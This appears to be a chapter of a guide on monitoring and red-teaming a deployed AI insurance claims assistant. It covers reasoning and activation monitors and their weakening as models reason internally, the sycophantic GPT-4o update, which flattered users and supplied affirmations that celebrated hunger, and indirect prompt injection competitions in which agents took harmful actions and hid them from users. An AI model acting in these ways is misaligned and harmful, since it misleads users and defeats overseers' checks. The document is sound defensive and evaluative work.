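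Evidence from the Kenyan clinics suggests that an organization relying on a model judge alone can overestimate an improvement. Physicians who reviewed the visits found 13 percent fewer treatment errors and 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the tool. GPT-4.1, rating study visits, found 22 percent fewer treatment errors and 19 percent fewer diagnostic errors.

### Monitors that read reasoning or internal activity

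Judges and classifiers normally check only a system's outputs and actions. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can check this text for signs of problems. For example, the claims assistant's reasoning might include a statement that a policy number belonged to someone else. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues call the approach promising but warn that it misses some misbehavior and may stop working as models develop.

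Some of that decline has now happened. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor can learn less from a model's text when the model works out more internally. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

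Developers are therefore building monitors that use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which favors informative descriptions. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. However, the training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

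A simpler approach uses single neurons, the small units that make up a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons in open-weight models generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Such neurons could suit an organization that runs its own model and has no labeled examples yet.

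Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on translations of a model's internal activity, but its interpretability team said in December 2026 that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute similarly says of monitoring in general that many techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. An insurer that rents its model can't read the model's internal activity itself. It could ask whether the provider monitors that activity, but should plan its own checks as if the provider does not.

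### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them.

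OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the decision to launch. The company had several signals beforehand:

| Signal before launch | What it indicated | How OpenAI used it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good results | Supported the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Main reason for the launch |
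| Expert testers | Some felt the behavior was slightly off | Overruled |
| Test for sycophancy | No such test in the launch process | None |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become a launch test. The expert testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Managers chose to rely on favorable numbers over a vague human warning.

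The trial results were not fully independent of the model's training, because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Among other changes, the update had added these ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and it acknowledges that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in the trial, whether or not its advice was good.

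OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. The company watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring caught the problem quickly, but only after the model had reached all of its users.

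OpenAI now calls the launch a mistake and says it should have paid closer attention to the testers. It has added sycophancy tests and says it will block a launch over behavior problems even when trial results look good. OpenAI's account omits how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so nobody outside the company can judge how reliable their warnings are. A team in the same position can delay the launch for a day or two, which is less disruptive than canceling it, and have people read conversations from the trial to look for whatever the testers noticed.

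### An AI medical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. From July to September 2024, staff could press a button in the patient record to get advice from a system built on GPT-4o. They used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians then reviewed 1,469 of the records.

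The system did very well by most measures. Its advice fit local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, and reviewers found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4 percent. Some of these errors involved local context. The system read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level as abnormal that was normal at Nairobi's altitude.

The reviewers also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8 percent). They rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problem was unsuitable medication, followed by failure to mention a serious possible diagnosis. In 67 of the 115 cases, the clinician adopted some or all of the harmful advice in the final notes. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result.

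The clinicians' first notes had raised safety concerns in 547 cases, so care already carried risk without the system. The system reduced an existing risk in 118 cases, more than the 67 in which harmful advice got through. But those 118 were only about a fifth of the existing risks, and clinicians followed more than half of the harmful recommendations.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the high average performance hid this harm. But a small random sample would probably have revealed it, since at a rate of 7.8 percent, a sample of 50 records has a 98 percent chance of including at least one case. A monitoring program would have missed the harm only if it measured nothing but agreement with guidelines, because a response can follow the guidelines in general and still recommend one wrong drug. The insurer could make the same mistake if it scored whether answers match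 the policy wording but not what a customer would lose by following them.

Penda later introduced a version that gave advice automatically. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this version, run between April and July 2025 with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favored the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

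Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms but not about rare ones. Detecting a modest difference in admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers chose not to extend the trial. The physicians' review of individual records is still the more sensitive test, although it measures bad advice rather than injuries to patients.

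### What complaints and ratings add

Complaints can reveal problems for which nobody has built an indicator. A policyholder may write that the assistant keeps asking for a dead parent's signature, which no classifier would look for. At Mayo, specialists who correct the algorithms' output report errors through a ticket system, and some faults became clear only after many tickets had come in. People who do the work themselves also notice early when a fault slows them down. One algorithm that outlines arteries often produced no output, and when it did, the specialists needed a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19.

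But people can complain only about what they notice. A customer will probably be angry if the assistant says a claim is covered and staff later cancel it, but one who is wrongly told that a loss is not covered may believe it and never write in. In the Kenyan trial, expert reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool, but patients in both groups gave the same median satisfaction score of 4.0. The patients apparently did not notice the difference, so they might not notice a decline either.

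Even people who notice a fault often don't report it. Hospitals seldom report problems with medical devices, so *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists recheck a random selection of the X-rays that an AI system has marked as normal. Counts can also be misleadingly high. The recorded uses of one Mayo algorithm suddenly jumped because a single new user was clicking on the wrong results.

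The insurer can estimate how many errors go unreported by comparing complaints with a random sample of conversations. Suppose staff read 6,000 random conversations in a month and find 60 wrong answers, a rate of 1 percent. At 20,000 conversations a day, that implies about 200 wrong answers a day. If customers complain about four of them, they report only one error in 50. The insurer can repeat the comparison for customers over 70, people writing in a second language and anyone else who may be less likely to complain. If younger customers report one error in 40 but older ones report only one in 200, few complaints from older customers would not show that the assistant serves them well.

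## Red teaming a system that is already in use

Samples, classifiers and complaints reveal only failures that have already happened. Red teamers look for weaknesses that have not yet caused a failure, so that the insurer can fix them before anybody exploits them.

Before release, testers often attack a model on its own or with stand-ins for its tools. In live use, the claims tool has real permissions and the document store holds the current documents, so testers can find faults in how the parts fit together. They also know how the system has already failed. The fence errors showed that the search can return a passage from the wrong policy, and a tester can check whether a customer could deliberately cause this to get a loss covered.

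However, these tests can harm real people. If a tester opens a claim on a stranger's policy, that customer then has a false claim on their record, and the insurer's software may send them a message about it.

### When to test

The insurer might schedule a full exercise twice a year and add smaller ones when something changes, such as the model version, a tool or a data source. For example, if the insurer starts letting customers upload repair estimates, the assistant will read text that strangers wrote, and an attacker could hide instructions in it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the chat. Two people could test the upload feature in a day without repeating the full exercise.

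A report of a new attack on another company's system also justifies a test, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. After an incident, testers should look for similar failures. If the search mixed up the Standard and Premier policies for a question about fences, it may do the same for a question about bicycles.

### The procedure

| Step | The insurer's decision |
|---|---|
| Scope and permissions | Testers may attack the chat assistant and its claims tool, but not the phone lines or staff accounts; the heads of claims and IT security sign the permission |
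| Live system or copy | A copy built from last night's system snapshot, then a few attempts on the live assistant |
| Threat scenarios | A stranger opens a claim on someone else's policy; a customer gets an excluded loss covered; a hidden instruction in an uploaded estimate changes a claim |
| Testers | Two security staff, ten claims handlers and policyholders, and an automated attacker |
| Severity scale | Critical: exposes another customer's data or money; serious: opens a claim that the policy does not cover; minor: gives a wrong answer but takes no action |
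| Stop rule | Testers stop if they reach a real customer's record, if the live service slows down, or once they have confirmed a critical weakness |
| Report | Each weakness, with its severity, the number of attempts and successes, and the versions in use |
| Fix and retest | A named owner fixes the weakness by an agreed date, and a different tester attacks it again |

The insurer should also check that its contract with the model's provider allows the test. A provider that mistook the test for a real attack could suspend the insurer's account, which would shut down the live assistant.

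Most of the testing belongs on the copy, where a successful attack harms nobody. But the copy can differ from the live system in ways nobody noticed, such as a permission granted only on the live claims database. The insurer can therefore repeat a few important attacks on the live assistant, using invented policyholders whose claims can't lead to a payment. It needs a list of those sessions to exclude them from its indicators. Otherwise, if testers opened 20 false claims in a day and staff canceled them all, the count of canceled claims would rise from the usual 20 to 40 and exceed the alarm threshold of 35.

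Testers should rate an attack's severity separately from how often it works. An attack that exposes medical details once in 50 attempts is still critical, because the attacker can keep trying.

In the retest, the second tester should try other versions of the attack as well as the original, because a fix may block only the exact wording that the first tester used. The fix may also make the assistant refuse genuine claims, which running the reference set again would show.

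### Choosing the testers

| Testers | What they tend to find | What they tend to miss | Cost for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal experts | Faults in how the parts fit together, such as a tool with too many permissions | Flaws in their own assumptions | Two people for a week, or 80 hours |
| Affected users and domain experts | Harmful answers that look right to an engineer | Technical attacks | Ten people for half a day, or 40 hours, plus payment for the policyholders |
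| Automated attackers | Known kinds of attack, in thousands of variants | Attacks that depend on knowing the business | A service fee, computing, and staff time to sort the results |
| Public reward schemes | Attacks that nobody inside the company expected | Harms that earn no reward | Rewards, plus staff time to judge the reports |

Technical staff are a poor substitute for testers who know the field where the system is used. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research in which most employees who did red teaming had limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics. An engineer might mark an answer about an insurance claim as correct, while a claims handler would know at once that it will lead the customer to throw away damaged goods before an inspector has seen them. The paper adds that most testing is only in English, and that prolonged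 exposure to harmful content can hurt the testers.

Automated attackers are easy to rerun, which suits a system that changes every few weeks, but they miss many attacks. *GreyZone* (2026) evaluated four automated red-teaming services on 46 attack scenarios in ten independently developed applications and found that together they covered only 18. An insurer that gets a clean result from one such service has therefore learned little about the attacks that service doesn't cover.

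A large number of successful attacks can also be misleading, because many may be the same attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and warns that a bigger collection may just contain more repeats. The insurer should group successful attacks by the weakness they exploit before counting them, so that forty prompts that exploit the same missing permission check count as one finding.

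The largest rewards in public schemes can be expensive. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). An insurer would offer far less, but would also need staff who can tell a real weakness from a harmless oddity. A public scheme on the live assistant invites strangers to attack a system that holds customers' records, so the insurer should give them a copy that holds invented records instead.

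### What the public competitions found

The largest body of published results comes from competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In one held from March 8 to April 6, 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. The organizers wrote 44 scenarios in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a definition of success. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. AI judges assessed the results, and participants could appeal to human experts.

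*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempted attacks, over 62,000 of which succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every type of scenario tested. Indirect attacks succeeded at an average rate of 27.1 percent per user session, against 5.7 percent for direct ones. If the same holds for the claims assistant, the upload feature is a bigger danger than the chat window.

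The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and the figure approached 100 percent for most models with ten attempts. More capable models were not reliably more resistant to the attacks.

The competition was cheap for its sponsors. Gray Swan awarded prizes to 161 people from a pool of $171,800, which works out to less than $3 for each successful attack. This figure excludes the cost of the platform and the judging, as well as the other participants' many hours of unpaid work.

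*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor that focused on indirect attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The insurer's testers therefore have to check the claims database as well as the assistant's replies.

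Attacks succeeded in between 0.5 percent of attempts, on Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5 percent, on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the most resistant model failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

Participants did not run out of attacks, and for every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, but none of those taken from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A deployer therefore can't assume it is safe from a published attack just because it uses a different model.

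The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six further rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public reward scheme for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, which should give results closer to real use than tests with simulated tools. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

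### How to read a success rate

Suppose an attack on the claims assistant works in 2 percent of independent attempts. Someone who tries it 50 times has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent |
| 10 | 18 percent |
| 50 | 64 percent |
| 200 | 98 percent |

Ten attempts will usually miss a failure as rare as the wrong answer to the flood question, which the assistant gives one time in fifty, and the testers may then report that the assistant resisted the attack. Every report needs to state the number of attempts, because no successes in 1,000 attempts is much stronger evidence of resistance than no successes in 10.

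If an attack never succeeds in testing, the upper limit on its true success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. The same rule applies to a sample of conversations in which no harm is found. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) ran an automated attacker against a defended agent 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. In three scenarios the attacker never succeeded, but its true success rate in each could still be as high as about 6 percent. Retests after a fix have the same limitation. If an attack worked in 6 of 50 attempts before a fix and in none of 50 afterward, the fix almost certainly helped, but the attack may still work one time in twenty.

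In the same experiment, the attacker succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20 percent of the time in nine. An average over all 21 scenarios would describe few of them well. The insurer should report a rate for each scenario, because an attacker will choose one that works.

The 64 percent figure also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose testers try 50 different approaches once each and one works, giving a success rate of 2 percent. If that approach works every time, anyone who learns it will succeed on the first attempt. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks to see whether they would work again. On the Claude and GPT models, which had some of the lowest attack success rates in the competition, at least half of the attacks worked again on the model they had originally beaten.

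An insurer should therefore ask its testers how many of the approaches they tried worked at least once, and how often the best one works when they repeat it. The first number shows how hard it is to find a way in, and the second shows how much damage someone could do after finding it.

Reports also differ in what they count as an attempt. In the second competition, participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and decide whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions, so a company could accurately quote whichever rate suited it.

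Competition rates do not predict how often real attacks will succeed. Participants in the second competition could see the agent's whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The bound holds for an average participant, but beginners made many of the attempts, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often than the average.

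### The voting-information test and the choice of interface

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search features. The researchers asked them common questions copied word for word from Google's search suggestions, so the test measured failures in everyday use rather than resistance to attack.

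Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained outdated or inaccurate facts, and 5.9 percent could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The paper gives a total of 151,872 answers for the whole project but no size for the October sample, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the October figures, which drew the most attention.

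The chatbots gave no usable answer to 32 percent of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. A team that tested only in English would have missed the higher failure rate in Spanish.

NPR covered the results on November 2 in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, the interface developers use to send requests to a model. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers from the API and the website and found them similar. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes the NPR report, describes the comparison as separate and internal, so it does little to settle the matter for outsiders.

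Both sides could be right. A request through the API can bypass some of the instructions, filters and search tools the company adds to the model on its website. The difference between the API and the website might have been small in October and large a month later. Anthropic said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve answers to requests for voting advice, and a test through the API would probably not show the effect.

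States United's *AI and Elections* avoided this problem by using the products as voters do. Its tests included a free ChatGPT subscription, Google's AI in a private browser window, and Google's AI in an account with a history of browsing sites skeptical of elections. Testing this way is slower, and few teams could collect 150,000 answers by hand. A practical compromise is to run most questions through the API, repeat a few hundred at random through the consumer product, and publish both error rates. The insurer's testers should likewise use the chat window on its website, because a request sent straight to the model would skip the output filter and the insurer's instructions.

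NPR also ran its own small test, which was closer to red teaming. Its reporters posed as three voters and asked five chatbots for voting recommendations. All five declined at first, so testers who stopped after the first reply would have passed them all. After two or three prompts, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative voter.

OpenAI objected that the experiment sought to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most people use ChatGPT. Anthropic said requests about whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01 percent of US Claude conversations in one week of September. These are fair points about how common such use is, but NPR's test showed that the refusals could fail. NPR did not claim to measure how often they do.

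### Turning findings into monitoring

Each weakness the testers find should lead to a lasting change. Suppose they find a way to open a claim on a stranger's policy. The insurer can change a control by making the claims tool reject any policy number that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer. It can add several versions of the attack to the reference set, so that a later change to the model or its instructions can't bring the weakness back unnoticed. It can also use the number of requests the new check blocks each day as an indicator, since a sudden rise would mean that someone has started trying the attack.

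The control matters most here because it does not depend on the model's judgment. Because some attacks worked across many models, Dziemian and colleagues also recommend defenses in the surrounding system, such as limiting what an agent can do and separating untrusted text from the instructions that control it. For a weakness that no simple check can block, such as misleading advice about cover, the insurer has to rely more on the reference set and on reading conversations.

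### Planted tests of the monitors

Red teamers can also test whether the insurer would notice an attack. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to evaluate monitoring and alerts, and they warn that too many false alarms can tire staff and hide real incidents. The nightly classifier from the earlier example carries this risk, because 200 of the 218 conversations it flags are harmless.

In a planted test, the insurer adds known harmful conversations to the ones the classifier checks and counts how many of them staff catch. It might plant 50 over two weeks, a few each night. Testers base them on past incidents and successful attacks, with invented customers and new wording. Only two people know which conversations are planted, because staff who knew a test was under way would read more carefully than usual. The planted conversations should go into the classifier's queue but not into the permanent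 log, which must contain only real events. Staff also have to remove them before anyone calculates the week's indicators or contacts a customer.

The classifier flags 45 of the 50 cases, and the readers recognize 41 of those 45 as harmful. Together they catch 82 percent of the cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 69 to 90 percent. The classifier misses five cases and the readers miss four, so improving the classifier alone would prevent only about half of the misses.

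The insurer can use the result to correct its count of real cases. If staff normally confirm 16 harmful conversations a day, the true number is probably about 20 (16 divided by 0.82). The interval for the catch rate gives a range of roughly 18 to 23. To estimate the catch rate to within 5 percentage points, the insurer would need to plant about 230 cases.

This calculation assumes that planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones, but they may be easier. Testers tend to write clear examples, and every example describes a known kind of harm. The catch rate for an unfamiliar kind could be much lower than 82 percent. The insurer can reduce the problem by asking claims handlers who do not work on monitoring to write some of the cases.

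### Whether red teaming is mostly reassurance

Critics argue that red teaming has no agreed meaning. One company may hire specialists for months while another asks a few employees to try some prompts for an afternoon, and both can say they red-teamed their product. Majumdar and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues for the lack of consensus on scope, structure and assessment, and for the concern that the practice may sometimes be performative. The competition results give this criticism some support, because the same result can be reported as 3.2 or 12.8 percent depending on the denominator, and red teamers can succeed often in one scenario but never in another.

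*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* accepts much of this criticism but blames the narrowness of current practice. Most AI red teams look for flaws in a model, whereas the older military and security practice also challenged plans and assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, with people from legal, management and other non-technical teams taking part. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. They write that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless organizations track the issues found, fix the riskiest first and verify that the fixes have not caused new problems.

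The emphasis on follow-up is convincing, since an unfixed weakness is as dangerous after a test as before it. The wider scope is harder to judge because the paper offers a framework without a trial of it. It also acknowledges that methods from computer security may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically. A broader exercise could also make the inconsistency worse, because reports from two teams that question an insurer's whole business plan will be even harder to compare than two sets of attacks.

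Later work addresses the inconsistency more directly. *GreyZone* gives every scenario a written security policy, a goal for the attacker and limits on what the attacker may do, and it uses the application's own records to check whether the attack succeeded. The competition in *Adaptive Adversaries* ran 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones on the same model, so they can be compared. Testers can use these methods to tell whether one automated attacker is better than another, but not whether the scenarios include the attack that will matter to a particular insurer. People who know the business still have to look for that attack.

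To check whether its red teaming provides more than reassurance, a board should start with the last report and ask how many attempts the testers made, whether they used the same interface as customers, who decided what was out of scope, and which weaknesses remain open. The head of claims should not be the only person to answer, for the same reason that someone outside the department has to approve low risk ratings. If testers in September can repeat an attack from the March report, the insurer has left a known weakness open for someone else to find.

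## Watching models, data and tools supplied by third parties

Red teamers normally have permission to attack only the insurer's own systems, so they learn little about the companies that supply its models, data and tools. Any of these suppliers can change its product, have data stolen or shut down without any action by the insurer.

In this example, an industry association supplies some of the standard policy wording, and an analytics service records how customers use the chat window.

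| Supplier | What can change or fail without the insurer acting | What the insurer might notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | New server software, changed defaults, retirement of the model | Different answers to the reference set |
| Cloud host, which runs the insurer's part of the assistant | An outage, or a stolen administrator password | Slow or missing replies |
| Industry association | A revised clause, or an error in one | More canceled claims, up to three days late |
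| Authors of software packages | A faulty or malicious new version | Often nothing |
| Maker of the claims tool | A renamed field or a wider permission | Errors in the tool's log entries |
| Analytics service | Theft of the data it has collected | Nothing, until the service sends a notice |

The insurer's indicators and reference set measure how the assistant behaves. They can't detect the theft of analytics data from a supplier, because copying the data doesn't make the assistant's answers about fences any worse.

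### From inventory to exit

Monitoring starts with an inventory. Each entry names a component, its exact version, its supplier, the data and passwords it can access, and the employee who deals with the supplier. NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework, recommends listing every outside party with access to the organization's content. The analytics service belongs on this list, though an engineer drawing a diagram of the assistant would probably leave it out.

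The insurer then ranks the entries by the worst harm each could cause in a day. Price is a poor measure of that harm, because a free software package may run on the machine that holds the passwords to the claims database.

Next, the insurer should check third-party products before adopting them. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the framework's playbook, lists some warning signs in a supplier: an inconsistent release schedule, sparse documentation, and updates that don't work with older software. The Profile also recommends searching incident and vulnerability databases. If the product is a model, the insurer should also test it on its reference set and find out how long the provider keeps old versions available.

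NIST's playbook suggests a backup for vital systems, and the Profile notes that this may include manual processing. Suppose a clerk needs six minutes per conversation. The insurer would need 250 people a day to handle all 20,000 conversations, but only 13 to handle the 1,000 that lead to a claim. It could therefore plan to have staff open claims while a second model answers simple questions. It should try this for an hour every few months, because the second model may need different instructions and the staff may have forgotten the procedure.

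Finally, the insurer decides in advance what would make it stop using a supplier, such as a second late incident notice. When it stops, it revokes the supplier's passwords, removes the software and asks for written confirmation that the supplier has deleted the insurer's data. The insurer keeps its own logs and snapshots.

NIST's suggestions include no frequencies or pass marks, so two companies could follow them with very different amounts of effort. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterward.

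### Models whose code and data the supplier withholds

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators expect a bank to monitor a vendor's model even if the vendor does not share the code, data or methodology behind it. The bank should validate the model or hire someone to do it, and learn what it can about the design, development data and performance. It should keep comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes to check that the model is accurate, reliable and still fit for its purpose. If the bank has had the model customized, it should document and justify the changes.

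For example, a bank can test a credit-scoring model without seeing the formula. If the model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 450 do, its predictions for that group were too low. But the bank can't tell whether the cause was a flaw in the formula or a recession that no formula would have predicted. The regulators also don't specify how much a bank must learn about the development data if the vendor refuses to share it.

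The guidance excludes generative AI, but the insurer's count of canceled claims is the same kind of evidence, and the insurer can collect it without help from the model's provider.

### Continuing checks

Providers announce changes and retirement dates by email or on a web page. The emails often go to whoever opened the account, who may have left, so the insurer should use a shared mailbox that two people read. The insurer should also put each retirement date in a calendar and start comparing the replacement model with the current one at least three months before that date.

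Security advisories cover known flaws in software packages, and many are machine-readable. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) lists two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package. The insurer's software can compare every new advisory with the inventory within an hour, but an advisory appears only after somebody has found the problem.

The insurer's own scheduled tests, including the statistical tests for unannounced model changes, cover changes in behavior that no supplier has reported.

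Incident notices cover thefts and break-ins, but a customer can be affected without receiving one. In August 2025, the sales software supplier Salesloft Drift disclosed a security incident. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, had received no notice that it was affected, but it investigated anyway and found one exposed email account. The insurer should also investigate whenever the news reports a security incident at a supplier on its inventory.

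### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three faults in the company's servers made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

From August 5, Anthropic's software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed requests across servers raised the share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a user could get poor answers throughout a conversation.

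A separate fault, introduced on August 25, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious errors into code. The remaining fault came from a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

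Anthropic's internal tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were too noisy. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff didn't immediately connect them with the load change. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on live servers. Its evaluations still failed at first to reproduce the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, although those complaints had different causes.

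If the claims assistant had used Sonnet 4, about 16 of the 2,000 answers in a mid-August snapshot would have come from the wrong servers. Even if all 16 had been wrong, the pass rate would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A snapshot taken in the worst hour would have included about 320 answers from the wrong servers. If half of those had failed, the pass rate would have fallen by 8 points, but a weekly snapshot would probably have run at some other time.

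The stray characters were much easier to find. A nightly search of the log for unexpected alphabets would have caught them, and Anthropic has since added a similar test to its process. The insurer also has an advantage over the provider's engineers because it can read its own customers' conversations, within the limits of privacy law.

Customers who used the model through Amazon or Google had far less trouble. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI, and neither of the other faults affected these services. An insurer that sent its reference set through two services when misrouting peaked might have seen different results, which would have suggested that the problem was in the servers rather than the model.

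Anthropic's notices would not have helped much in August. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes a notice that a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had been degraded from August 5 to September 4. Anthropic had deployed a fix by the time he posted it on September 9. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status page for the incident, linked to the full account on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

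### The Mixpanel breach

OpenAI used an analytics company, Mixpanel, to study how people used the website where developers manage their accounts. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* states that the company detected a smishing (text-message phishing) campaign on November 8, 2025. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on November 9 that an attacker had exported a dataset containing customer information. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on November 25 it shared the dataset with OpenAI. OpenAI published its notice the next day.

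The dataset may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. It contained no conversations, passwords or API keys (the codes that let a customer's software use the model). In December, OpenAI corrected its description of the people affected to include a limited number of ChatGPT users as well as developers.

If the insurer had been an OpenAI customer, the people at risk would have been the staff who ran its account. A criminal who knew their names, addresses and account identifiers could send them a convincing message that appeared to come from OpenAI and asked for the API key. No log or reference set at the insurer would have shown that the data had been stolen. Unless it noticed a suspicious email, the insurer would have depended on a notice that had to pass through two companies.

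OpenAI notified its customers quickly once it had the dataset, but they still waited more than two weeks after Mixpanel first detected the attack. An incident-reporting deadline in the insurer's contract with a supplier is therefore of limited use unless that supplier sets a similar deadline for its own suppliers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, which protects future data but not the data the attacker had already exported.

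The insurer can reduce the damage in advance by registering its account under a shared address that doesn't include a person's name, and by keeping customers' messages out of its own analytics service. Analytics services are easy to overlook. In August 2026, Cypress, a maker of software-testing tools, reported an incident affecting a different analytics tool, Metabase (Cypress, 2026).

### The LiteLLM compromise

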